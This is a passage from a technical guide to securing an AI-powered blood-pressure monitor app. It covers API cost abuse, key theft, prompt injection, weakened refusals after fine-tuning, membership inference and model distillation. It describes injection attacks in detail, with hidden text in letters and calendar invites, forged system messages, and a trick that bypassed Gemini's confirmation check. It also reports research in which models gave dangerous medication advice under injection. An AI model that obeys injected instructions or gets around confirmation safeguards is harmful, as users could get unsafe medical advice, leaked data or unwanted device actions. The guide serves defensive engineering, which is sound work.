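The table compares normal use with two kinds of abuse. The abusive account sends one request a minute, and each produces 17,000 output tokens, roughly the average in Liu and colleagues' test. This figure assumes a reasoning model. With the resold key, the reseller's customers send 500,000 requests every eight hours, as in the case Google reported. Their requests are longer because they use the model for programming.

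| Use | Requests per day | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary users, two questions each | 20,000 | 1,500 | 300 | $135 |
| One abusive account | 1,440 | 1,500 | 17,000 | $250 |
| A resold key | 1,500,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 | $90,000 |

The abusive account costs more than all 10,000 ordinary users combined. The resold key costs $3,750 an hour, or more if a thief uses it to call a more expensive model.

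### Controls on the backend and at the provider

A limit of 50 questions a day would reduce the abusive account's cost from $250 to $8.69. If the backend also capped each answer at 1,000 tokens, including reasoning, the cost would fall to 69 cents. The cap must leave room for a complete answer, because a model that uses all its tokens on reasoning may return nothing useful. An attacker with 1,000 accounts could still cost the developer about $690 a day, but would need hundreds of activation codes to open them. A limit per device stops someone from opening several accounts on one phone.

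The backend has to apply these limits before it calls the model. If it counts only completed answers, a script can send 500 requests at once, and all of them may pass the check before the backend counts the first. The backend can prevent this by deducting each request's maximum cost in advance and refunding the unused part once the answer is complete. It should also stop the model when a user disconnects, or the developer may pay for text that nobody receives.

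None of this affects a thief who sends requests straight to the provider, so the developer also needs limits there.

| Control | Effect on an abusive account | Effect on a stolen key | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and device limits on the backend | Cap the loss | None | Before the next request |
| Output cap on the backend | Makes each request cheaper | None | During the answer |
| Provider's rate limit | Slows the loss | Slows the loss | Within seconds or minutes |
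| Hard spending limit at the provider | Caps the total | Caps the total | When the provider's count reaches the limit |
| Spending alert | None by itself | None by itself | When someone reads it and responds |
| Revocation | Blocks the account | Disables the key | After someone discovers the abuse |

A hard spending limit can save tens of thousands of dollars compared with an alert. With a hard limit of $300 a day, the resold key would stop working after about five minutes. If the provider's count of usage ran ten minutes late, the thief could spend another $625. An alert at the same threshold only sends a message. If it arrived at 11 p.m. and the developer read it at 7 a.m., the thief would have spent another $30,000.

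A hard limit is useful only if the thief cannot change it. Unit 42 warns that criminals who control a developer's account can remove billing limits and turn off alerts and logs. The backend's credentials should therefore allow only calls to the model, and only a separate, well-protected administrator account should be able to change the limits. Where the provider allows it, the developer should also restrict the key to the monitor's own model and to requests from the backend's network.

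Anomaly detection can catch theft before spending reaches the limit. The warning signs Shivam lists are sudden increases in requests, unfamiliar models or regions, and activity at odd hours. These would stand out for the monitor, because its key should call only one model, always from the same servers. They would have been harder to spot at METR, where normal usage varied so much.

Revoking a stolen key stops its use, but a thief who still controls the cloud account can create another. Sugue describes an attacker who repeatedly created and deleted short-lived service accounts while watching the billing page to see how much the victim owed. The developer would have to replace the keys and also remove the attacker from the cloud account.

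### Shared addresses and shared quotas

A usage limit for each user works better than one for each network address. Mobile carriers have fewer of the older IPv4 addresses than customers, so they often place many phones behind one. If the monitor's backend allowed 50 questions a day from each address, one person could use up the allowance for everyone sharing it. The same limit would barely slow an attacker who can switch addresses, and a single home connection using the newer IPv6 system typically has at least 2^64 of them. A generous limit per address still helps to slow repeated login attempts, which happen before the backend has identified the user.

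Providers' rate limits can cause the same problem, because they usually apply to the developer's whole account. If the provider allows the monitor 200,000 tokens a minute, counting input and output together, that is enough for about 111 ordinary questions. The abusive requests use 18,500 tokens each, so eleven a minute would exhaust the quota. The backend should therefore limit each user's tokens as well as their questions.

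Liu and colleagues simulated a server shared by honest users and attackers. When 10 per cent of requests were malicious, the number of honest requests handled per minute fell by half if answers could run to 32,000 tokens, and by 29 per cent if they were capped at 4,000. The simulated server worked on one request at a time, whereas commercial servers process many together, so the exact losses would differ in practice. The test also used only 100 ordinary questions and ten attack prompts.

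A hard spending limit gives an attacker another way to shut out honest users, because the service stops for everyone when spending reaches the limit. The separate overall limit for users without attestation reduces this risk. A second key with its own spending limit, stored away from the first, would let the developer restore the service after a theft. While the service is down, the app can show its stored advice about missed doses.

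## Prompt injection through the user, the app and the device's sensors

Logins, bound tokens and spending limits control who may use the monitor's model and how much. They don't restrict the instructions a request can contain, so a genuine app on an attested phone can still send malicious ones. Prompt injection is direct when the attacker sends the instructions to the model, and indirect when the attacker puts them in something the app will read later, such as a web page.

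### Why instructions and data arrive together

Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection. An attacker could type part of a database command into a web form, and the database would run it. Developers now prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately, so the database never runs the text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent defence.

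When the monitor's request reaches the inference server, the server joins all the messages into one sequence. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that special tokens mark which parts are system, user, assistant and tool messages. The model then calculates

P(next token | developer's tokens, document's tokens, user's tokens)

and any earlier token can influence the result. A well-built server stops users from inserting the special tokens themselves. Even so, the model has only learned from examples that text after one marker usually takes priority over text after another. Nothing in the calculation prevents a sentence in a clinic letter from working as an instruction. The letter has to influence the answer somehow, or there would be no reason to include it.

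The markers may not even separate a document from the user's own words. In Anthropic's format, for example, tool results go back to the model as labelled blocks inside a user message.

David C therefore thinks developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that an outsider can trick into using permissions the outsider doesn't have. He advises developers to reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it can do, and not to use a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

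### Hostile text from the user

The monitor's user can type that the rule about doses no longer applies, or ask about doses as part of a story. If this works, the user is usually the person most at risk. The developer may also lose money to people who use the heart-health model as a free general assistant, or face a complaint about advice that the system prompt was supposed to prevent. Other patients are at risk only if the model can access their data.

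In the direct layout, the developer has no machine between the phone and the model that could check the text. A filter inside the app doesn't help against the phone's owner, who can remove it. The provider may run its own safety filters, but these look for generally dangerous content and don't cover the monitor's rule on doses. A backend gives the developer a place to check the text, but a backend that forwards everything unchecked is no better than the direct layout.

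Users can also try to make the model reveal its system prompt, which is part of the text it processes. They can try to override an instruction to keep the prompt secret, and a filter that searches answers for its exact wording will miss a translation or a summary. In the direct layout, users can read the prompt in the phone's traffic without tricking the model, and Gao and colleagues found many prompts this way. A developer should assume that users will read the system prompt and leave out passwords, keys and other customers' details. The rule about doses can stay, because it does no harm if it becomes public.

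### Requests from an altered client

An owner who changes the request the device sends may not need clever wording. If the backend accepts the conversation history from the client, the owner can rewrite that history.

*When AI Meets the Web* (2025) found this flaw in third-party chatbot plugins for websites. The plugins accepted whatever conversation history the visitor's browser sent, including invented messages. All but one of the vulnerable plugins accepted forged messages in both the assistant and system roles, and the model treated a forged system message as further instructions from the developer. The plugins' logs left out system messages, so a site owner reading the logs would not have seen the attack.

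Training a model to rank instructions by their source offers no protection here, because the attacker's text has the highest rank. Attackers can also forge assistant messages. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) cites research in which such messages bypassed models' safety training.

The table compares how two backends handle a request about the missed tablet that the monitor's owner has altered. One forwards the altered request, and the other builds the prompt itself.

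| Part of the request | What the altered client sends | Backend forwards it | Backend builds the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name | The name of the base model | The base model answers, without its heart-health training | Backend ignores the field and uses the monitor's model |
| System message | A new rule that allows changes of dose | The model receives it as the developer's rule | Backend rejects the field and adds its own system prompt |
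| Earlier turns | An invented reply approving a double dose | The model continues from the false reply | Backend loads the conversation it stored |
| Readings | A sentence where a number should be | The sentence enters the prompt | Backend accepts only plausible numbers |
| Question | "Should I take two tonight?" | The model receives it | The model receives it, always as a user message |

Building the prompt on the server completely blocks the first four changes, using ordinary code rather than a language model's judgement. The server must still pass the question to the model, so the owner can still try hostile wording there.

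A backend that stores conversations also has to check that each one belongs to the account asking for it. A developer who would rather not keep medical conversations can leave the history on the phone and attach a code to it:

code = MAC(secret key, account, conversation, all messages so far)

MAC stands for message authentication code, the same kind of code that protects the contents of a JWT. The backend recalculates it when the history comes back and rejects any history that has changed. *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (2026) recommends authenticating stored history in this or a similar way. The code proves only that the backend has processed these messages before, so a hostile sentence that the user typed at the second turn will still pass the check at the ninth. The owner can also resubmit an earlier version of the conversation, unless the backend keeps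 a count of the turns.

Owners who alter their own apps mainly harm the developer, but anyone else who alters the request harms the user, for example through a tampered copy of the app or a connection that accepts false certificates.

### Text the user never wrote

Indirect injection harms people who have done nothing unusual. The monitor's user might import a clinic letter, photograph a tablet packet or open a web page about salt. Any of these can contain an instruction to the model in print too small or faint for the user to notice. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* lists other ways to hide instructions, including in invisible characters and a file's metadata. A microphone has the same weakness, because speech recognition may transcribe a television or another person in the room along with the user.

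This text often arrives without a record of its source. If the app extracts the words from a photo and adds them to the user's question, the backend receives a single user message and can't distinguish the two. If the app sends everything directly to the provider, the developer can't separate them later. The app should send the text from each source in its own field, so that the backend can label it, check it or leave it out.

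*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as the people receiving them.

The cuff's readings are much safer than a letter because a number between 40 and 300 can't contain an instruction, although the owner can falsify it. Text that accompanies a reading, such as a note or a Bluetooth device's name, needs the same caution as any other outside text.

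### Two experiments on medical advice

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The researchers ran each of 12 medical scenarios on each model three times with an injection and three times without. In the runs with an injection, a program added hidden text to the patient's message at the third of six turns. In some scenarios this text contained a bad recommendation tailored to the patient's details, and in others it cited invented studies or guidelines. The researchers checked whether the model made the unsafe recommendation at the fourth turn.

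The injection produced bad advice in 102 of 108 conversations (94 per cent), compared with 4 of 108 without an injection. In the scenario closest to the monitor, the attack promoted red ginseng to a patient with high blood pressure and succeeded all nine times. At the sixth turn, the bad advice was still present in 69 per cent of the attacked conversations. All six failed attacks were on Claude 3 Haiku, including all three attempts to make it recommend thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient.

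The team then tried the thalidomide scenario on three larger models, using code in the browser to add hidden text to the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four. None did so without the injection. Five runs is a very small sample. A model that recommended the drug only 55 per cent of the time would still do so in all five runs about once in 20 experiments. Providers have released newer models since the test in October 2025.

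An attacker who can run code in the patient's browser can usually also change the displayed answer, so a more resistant model would not protect that patient. The result matters more for imported documents, where the attacker controls only part of what the model receives. But the experiment put the false evidence in the patient's own message, which models generally rank above a document.

*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) tested both positions on 13 openly available models, six of them medically tuned. Another language model rated the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. Averaging the paper's results over the 13 models gives these rates of seriously harmful answers (rated 3 or 4).

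| Defence | Attack in the question | Attack in a document |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 28% |
| System prompt that ranks instructions by source | 80% | 27% |
| Small model that cleans the question | 69% | 26% |
| Small model that cleans the documents | 80% | 25% |
| Both cleaning models, working together | 73% | 24% |

The stronger system prompt made almost no difference on average, though results varied widely between models. When the attack was in a document, it reduced serious harm from 27 to 11 per cent for MedGemma 27B but raised it from 64 to 72 per cent for MMed-Llama. The combined defence also increased the share of harmless questions that Meditron 70B refused, from 16 per cent without any defence to 34 per cent.

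Lee, Jang and Choi call these filters diagnostic tools, so a commercial product may do better. The absolute rates they report are also uncertain, because the rating model's output was unreadable in 27 per cent of cases and they counted all of these as harmful. Judging by the reported figures, each model faced only 67 attacks in questions and 64 in documents under each defence. The two sets of attacks came from different collections of medical questions, so the position of the attack alone may not explain the gap between 80 and 28 per cent.

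Attacks placed in a document succeeded on average 43 per cent of the time against medically tuned models and 15 per cent against general ones. The two groups also differed in age and base model, so fine-tuning may explain only part of the gap.

### When the model can look things up or act

Even if the monitor's model has no tools, an injected instruction can make it give wrong advice or reveal what is already in its prompt. Wrong advice about blood-pressure tablets is serious, but an injected instruction can do more harm if the model can also search records, open links or control devices.

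*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* gives the example of a poorly secured hospital system in which a user tells the model to ignore its instructions and list patients with a particular diagnosis. If the model can search every patient's record, a single successful prompt could expose all of those records.

An assistant can also disclose data without the user noticing. According to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), a researcher used a hostile web page to make the assistant Grok send a user's chats and personal data to an outside address.

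*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrated 14 attack scenarios on Google's Gemini assistants. Using their own accounts, the researchers put instructions in calendar invitations, emails and shared files, then asked the assistant an ordinary question, such as what was in the calendar that week. The mildest attacks made it produce insults or advertising. Others deleted appointments, disclosed emails, started a video call, turned on a boiler or opened a motorised window. The attacker needed only the victim's email address and an ordinary computer.

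Nassi and colleagues rated 73 per cent of the threats as high to critical, on a scale they adapted from car security. Their demonstrations show that the actions were possible on a widely used product, but not how often an attack would succeed against the public. Google responded with classifiers, checks on web addresses and more requests for confirmation.

SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes how Yair later got around the new protections. On Android, Gemini's voice assistant could read out notifications, so anyone able to send the phone a message could supply text to the model. Google's system now blocked every attempt to plant an action that would start when the user next said "yes" or "thanks". Yair inferred that the system was checking whether the user's "yes" made sense as a reply to the assistant's last question.

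In the attack, the assistant asked permission for a harmful action in a form that the user did not hear or could not understand, together with a harmless question in the user's own language. The user's "yes" to the harmless question then passed the security check and authorised the harmful action. This way, Yair opened windows, started a video stream and saved a false name in the assistant's long-term memory. That memory belongs to the account, so the false name would also affect the user's other devices. He also had the assistant schedule a daily reading of the user's recent messages.

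SafeBreach reported the attack in August 2025, and Google confirmed in November that improved classifiers had stopped it. The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had used it outside the research. Users can remove this entry point by turning off Gemini's access to notifications.

### Tests with attackers who adapt

Researchers often test a defence against a fixed collection of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences by letting the attacker learn from each failure. Their programs proposed an attack, scored the result, revised the wording and tried again. Over 500 people also took part in an online competition to defeat some of the defences. Five of the 12 show how the main approaches did:

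- Spotlighting marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it from instructions, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. Fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1 per cent of the time, while adaptive ones succeeded over 95 per cent of the time against both.
- MetaSecAlign trains the model to resist instructions in outside data. Success rose from 2 per cent with fixed attacks to 96 per cent with adaptive ones.
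- PIGuard, a classifier that looks for injections, did better than three similar products but still let through 71 per cent. The other three let through over 90 per cent.
- MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request and looks for actions that occur both times. Adaptive attacks succeeded 76 per cent of the time, and 95 per cent once the attacker had full knowledge of the method.

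On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded on every case.

These conditions favoured the attacker, who had plenty of computing power and, for the classifiers, could see how confident the filter was in each decision. Someone attacking the monitor would see only its answers and would have 50 questions a day. That limit helps less than it might seem. If a filter misses 1 per cent of independent attempts, the chance of getting at least one through in *n* attempts is

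1 − 0.99^*n*

which is 39 per cent after one day and 95 per cent after six. An attacker who learns from each refusal would need fewer attempts. They could rehearse on their own monitor and then put the successful wording on a web page for other users to import.

Filters are still worth having because they stop careless attacks with little effort, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can always rephrase, and against products that promise to stop injection completely. He also recommends logging failed attempts, which can reveal an attacker who is still refining the wording.

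A check designed for one field may do better than a general filter. In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) studied systems in which several models discuss a patient's case. They noticed that a model that had followed an injection would usually reject the same text when asked to check it against the patient's findings. Their defence separates findings, such as symptoms, from judgements, such as diagnoses and recommendations, then checks each judgement against the findings alone and discards any they don't support. This lowered attack success to between 4 and 7 per cent on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, without reducing accuracy on cases with no attack.

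Sakib and colleagues report that the defence also held up against adaptive attacks. That is promising, but most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke were originally reported to keep attack success rates near zero, so a test by outside attackers would be more convincing. The method also depends on the patient's findings being genuine. It could reject a double dose that the patient's details do not support, but an attacker who can insert a false symptom may still get bad advice through.

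### Limiting the damage

The monitor's developer should assume that some injections will succeed and limit what they can do. David C repeats a rule from an online discussion: while a model is processing someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person. Someone who writes a web page about salt has no right to order tablets or read the user's history, so when a request includes that page, the backend should call the model without the tools for doing either.

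Least privilege also applies to the tools themselves. If the model supplies the patient's number to a tool that looks up past readings, an injected instruction can make it retrieve another patient's readings. If the backend takes the number from the user's login instead, the tool can return only that user's readings. The app should also display answers as plain text, because an app that automatically loads links or images from an answer can send private data to an attacker's server.

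Some useful features need both outside text and a tool. To set medication reminders from a clinic letter, the backend can first have a model without tools extract only a drug name from a fixed list, a dose and a time. Ordinary code then checks these values and discards everything else in the letter. A field that accepts only a number blocks hidden instructions but can still carry a false dose, so the user needs to compare the result with the letter.

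Confirmation works only if the user sees the action the software is about to take. The monitor's app should write the question using the values it will pass to the tool, and ask the user to press a button on a separate screen. The model should not be able to word the question or interpret a spoken "yes" as consent. If the app asked for confirmation too often, people would start approving requests automatically, so it should ask only for actions such as changing a reminder or sending readings to a clinic.

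Advice needs a different check, because bad advice can do harm even if the model calls no tool. The backend already waits for the complete answer to pad it, so it can also look for a recommendation to change a dose or take a named drug or supplement. If it finds one, it can send the app's stored advice about missed doses instead. This simple check would catch the ginseng recommendation if ginseng is on its list. It would miss an answer that calls a reading of 162 over 95 nothing to worry about, because that answer mentions no dose or drug.

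## How fine-tuning changes what an attacker can gain

The monitor's developer fine-tuned the model to give better answers about heart health. The same training can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests and can leave traces of patients' messages in the weights. A specialised model is also worth copying, and anyone who can slip examples into its training set may be able to change the advice every user gets.

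### Weaker refusals after harmless training

Providers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning could weaken these refusals even when none of the new examples was harmful. They suggested that fine-tuning might undo the earlier safety training, or that training a model to be helpful might conflict with training it to be safe.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on newer models. The researchers made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open chat models and gave each version 288 harmful requests. In 84 versions, the share of requests the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points. The table covers the seven main models, which the researchers tuned with LoRA on 1,600 examples, three times for each dataset.

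| Training data | Versions with weaker refusals | Median rise in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) | 15 of 21 | 15 points |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 3 of 21, all on one model | A few points at most on the other models |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0 of 21 | A few points at most |

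The MedQA result is only mildly reassuring about the monitor, because the monitor was trained on conversations in which somebody asks for help and gets it. Those conversations are closer in format to Alpaca than to MedQA's exam questions.

Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, weakened the model's refusals more than LoRA did. The original Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.7 per cent of the harmful requests. After training on the three instruction datasets, it complied with 34 to 59 per cent with LoRA and 54 to 84 per cent with full fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues tuned open models themselves, so these figures may not apply to a commercial service that screens training data or adds its own filters.

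Even the results that look harmless depend on the details of training. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B became substantially less safe after LoRA training on GSM8K, where Cao and colleagues found almost no loss of safety. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that training on harmless recordings can also weaken models that take speech as input, raising the success rate of attacks from single digits to as much as 87 per cent. The highest figure is a worst case, because the researchers had selected recordings that resembled harmful material.

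Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate harmful from harmless requests using the original model's internal values, then applied it unchanged to the tuned versions to find out what had changed inside them. The probe still separated the requests almost perfectly at the last token of the request in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92 per cent of harmful requests. But at the last token before the answer begins, the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 38 per cent of its original size in versions with weaker refusals, compared with 87 per cent in the others.

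This is evidence against forgetting as the explanation. The model still contains the information that a request is harmful, but that information leads to a refusal less often. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) likewise argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the output-side mechanism that produces refusals. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the shrinking gap causes the weaker refusals, and their probe was less accurate on requests from other collections.

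If the monitor's developer runs an open model, a probe trained on the base model could still work as a filter after fine-tuning. A developer who uses a provider's hosted model usually can't see the model's internal values and has to test its answers instead.

The developer should run those tests after every training run, even if the data has not changed. When Cao and colleagues repeated a run with a different random seed, the rate of harmful answers typically moved by about 5 points and sometimes by as much as 26. In 4 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset that they tuned with LoRA, the result crossed the ten-point threshold with some seeds but not others.

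A useful test is to send the same harmful requests to the base model and the tuned one. For the monitor, the set should include requests that a general safety test would miss, such as approval for a double dose or for stopping tablets suddenly. It also needs harmless questions, to catch a model that has begun to refuse too much. If 300 harmful requests produce no harmful answers, the true rate of harmful answers to similar requests could still be about 1 per cent. Developers can retrain a model that fails, either with refusals among the examples or with a method designed to preserve refusals. RefusalGuard, one such method, preserved refusals much better than standard LoRA while remaining competitive on the maths problems.

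### What the model reveals about its training data

A model has memorised a training example if it has learned that particular text, not only the general style of similar texts. In an extraction attack, the attacker gets the model to write out memorised text, perhaps by typing the beginning of a patient's message and asking for the rest. In membership inference, the attacker already has a text and tries to find out whether the developer trained the model on it.

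A standard membership test compares the fine-tuned model with its base model. For a candidate record *x*, the attacker calculates

score(*x*) = log *p*(*x*, tuned model) − log *p*(*x*, base model)

where *p* is the probability that a model assigns to the whole text. A high score means that fine-tuning made this text much more likely. Subtracting the base model's value allows for the fact that some texts are easy to predict anyway. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same comparison in the form of a ratio, and sets the threshold by the share of texts from outside the training set that the test wrongly flags.

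To calculate the score, the attacker needs the text of the record and the probabilities that the base and tuned models assign to each of its tokens. The base model's probabilities are easy to get if its weights are public. The tuned model's probabilities are available only if its interface returns them for text that the caller supplies. The monitor's backend returns plain answers, so nobody can calculate the score through the app as long as the backend also refuses any request option that would turn token probabilities on.

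Hiding the probabilities makes the attack harder but does not rule it out. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) adapts its attack to use only the model's text. The adapted version estimates the probabilities from how close the generated words are in meaning to the candidate record. The paper measures success by AUC, the chance that a random training record scores higher than a random one from outside the training data, so guessing gives 0.5. On medical conversations, the AUC fell only from 0.94 to 0.91. The paper gives no detection rate at a low false-positive rate for the text-only version. That rate matters more to someone who wants to be sure about one person.

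The next table shows results on two medical models for attackers who do have token probabilities.

| Model and training data | Attack | Training records found at 1% false positives | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, patients' questions with doctors' answers | Comparison with the base model | 1.8% | 0.80 |
| The same | In-context probing | 17.2% | 0.94 |
| Llemr, hospital records | Tuned model's probability alone | 1.5% | 0.54 |
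| Any | Guessing | 1.0% | 0.50 |

Comparison with the base model ranks training records above outside ones fairly well on average, but an attacker can use it to identify hardly any of them with confidence. Lu and colleagues' in-context probing attack does much better. The attacker puts an altered version of a record into the prompt and measures how much more likely the real one becomes. The altered version raises the likelihood of a new record much more than that of one the model has already learned.

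Lu and colleagues trained all the weights in two passes over the data. The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights, was 20 times the one they used for their other two main datasets. That probably encouraged memorisation. In a separate test with LoRA, their attack found 5.8 per cent of the training records with a smaller adapter and 9.2 per cent with one twice the size.

The figures for Llemr, a model that answers questions about hospital records, come from *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025). They tested 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from the training data and 10,000 from outside it. Rewording the pairs, as an attacker without the exact text would have to, made almost no difference. The near-chance result is encouraging, but it comes from simple attacks, and a weak result for one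 attack is weak evidence of how well others would work. On small models trained on other clinical text, the comparison with the base model gave an AUC of 0.67, and *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) raised it to 0.73 by concentrating on the tokens that are hardest for the model to predict.

### One patient's record

Suppose a clinic's heart programme supplied patients' messages, with names removed, for the monitor's training set. One reads, "I stopped my amlodipine in March because my ankles swelled. Today I'm at 171 over 102." An insurer has obtained a copy of the message and wants to know whether the sender attended that clinic. The developer has carelessly left token probabilities switched on.

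The message and its reply come to 60 tokens. On average, the log probability of each token is −1.7 under the tuned model and −2.2 under the base model, so the score is

60 × (−1.7 + 2.2) = 30

The insurer calculates the same score for similar messages from people who never attended the clinic, and finds that only 1 per cent of them exceed 28. The test flags the record. If the insurer's initial estimate that the patient attended is *π*, and the test flags a share *t* of training records and *f* of outside ones, the new estimate is

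*π* × *t* / (*π* × *t* + (1 − *π*) × *f*)

With the detection rates that Lu and colleagues measured, a flag changes the estimate as follows.

| Attack that flags the record | Initial estimate 1% | Initial estimate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the base model | 1.8% | 64% |
| In-context probing | 15% | 95% |

An insurer with no prior reason for suspicion learns little, but one that already thinks there is an even chance the person attended becomes nearly certain if the stronger attack flags their record. If that attack doesn't flag the record, the insurer can conclude almost nothing, because even the stronger attack misses 83 per cent of training records.

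The insurer in this example already knows the patient's blood pressure, so membership reveals only the link to the clinic. It would be worse if an attacker had most of a message but not the name of one drug. They could calculate the score with each possible drug in the gap and guess the one that scores highest. The rates above do not measure how often that would work.

### Cleaning the data and adding noise

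Removing identifiers such as names, addresses and exact dates limits what extraction can reveal. If the model repeats the message about swollen ankles, a stranger can't tell who wrote it. Removing identifiers doesn't stop the insurer, which can delete the same details from its own copy before running the test. Free text may also mention an unusual job or a rare illness that identifies someone as surely as a name.

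Duplicates increase memorisation because the model trains on the same words repeatedly. If each of the clinic's replies quoted the patient's message, the training set could contain that message five times. A search for exact copies would miss these repeats, so the developer also needs to look for long shared passages. Training order matters too. When Lu and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, records that came late in training were easier to detect because fewer later updates had overwritten them.

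Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the finished model. Take two training sets, *D* and *D′*, that differ only in the patient's record. Training is differentially private if, for every set of possible models *S*,

P(training on *D* gives a model in *S*) ≤ *e*^*ε* × P(training on *D′* gives a model in *S*) + *δ*

where *δ* is a very small allowance for failure. A smaller epsilon (*ε*) means more privacy. The usual method, DP-SGD, works during training. It calculates the change to the weights that each example calls for, cuts any large change down to a fixed maximum, adds the changes together and then adds random noise.

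Differential privacy also limits membership inference. At a false-positive rate *f*, no attack can identify more than a fraction *e*^*ε* × *f* + *δ* of the training records. With *ε* = 1 and *f* = 1 per cent, the limit is about 2.7 per cent. With *ε* = 10 and the same *f*, *e*^*ε* is about 22,000, so the formula gives a value above 100 per cent and sets no limit.

In practice, models trained with a large epsilon can still resist known attacks. Lu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model with LoRA and DP-SGD, and the best attack reached an AUC of 0.52 at *ε* = 10 and 0.54 at *ε* = 100. But DP-SGD's noise may not be the main reason the attack did so poorly. They also used a small adapter and a learning rate one-twentieth of the rate in their main medical test, and making epsilon ten times larger barely changed the result. Without a model trained the same way but without noise, nobody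 can tell how much the noise contributed.

The noise reduces accuracy, especially on material that appears in only a few examples. The monitor's model might still learn the standard advice on missed doses but fail to learn a warning about an uncommon drug combination. Accuracy usually drops more with small training sets, which have fewer examples to average out the noise. DP-SGD also takes more computation, so Lu and colleagues tested it on a smaller model.

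The differential privacy guarantee normally applies to each training example, but a patient may have sent 20 messages. The epsilon for all 20 together can be up to 20 times larger. The developer can limit how many messages each patient contributes, or treat all of a patient's messages as a single record when limiting their influence on the model.

For the monitor, it is safest to train on questions and answers that clinicians write for the purpose and that describe no real patients. If the developer needs real messages, training a small adapter on cleaned data is a reasonable start. The developer can then run the membership tests before release, with better access to the model than any outsider has, and retrain with stronger privacy protection if the tests identify too many training records.

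### Copying the model through its answers

A competitor can imitate the monitor's model without breaking into the server that holds its weights. The competitor sends the model thousands of questions, saves the answers and fine-tunes another model on the pairs. Developers routinely use this technique, called distillation, to make smaller versions of their own models. It is called model extraction when done without permission.

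The largest campaigns target general models. In February, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) described a campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning in the user's own language. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that by September, some campaigns against Google's models exceeded 100 million prompts. They covered text, images, audio and video, and the attackers used proxies, stolen credentials and fraudulent accounts to hide their identities.

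Other providers report similar activity. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies. DeepSeek made more than 150,000 of them, Moonshot 3.4 million and MiniMax 13 million. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first seen in July 2026, that extracted hidden reasoning by manipulating interactions with the company's models, without compromising any database.

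These numbers measure how much material the attackers collected, not how much they needed. They are also a poor estimate of what an attacker would need from the monitor's model, which answers a narrow range of questions. Google Threat Intelligence Group gives a hypothetical example of a rival targeting a custom model tuned for financial analysis.

An attacker probably needs far fewer answers to copy a narrow model than a general one. A competitor who started from the same open base model would only have to reproduce what the monitor's developer added. Cao and colleagues markedly changed their models' behaviour with 1,600 examples, and Google's tuning guide uses at most 1,000. Neither source measured copying, so this is an inference from how little data fine-tuning takes.

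If 5,000 answers are enough, ten accounts limited to 50 questions a day each could collect them in ten days, and the developer would pay about $34 for the model's use. At the same limit, a campaign of 100 million prompts would take 24,000 accounts 83 days. Query limits that would seriously slow the copying of a general model therefore give the monitor little protection.

Detection has to rely on the content and timing of questions as well as their number. Anthropic looks for many accounts that send variations of the same prompt, share payment methods or synchronize their activity. A new account that immediately uses its full allowance is another warning sign, according to a September 2026 advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns from three US government agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI.

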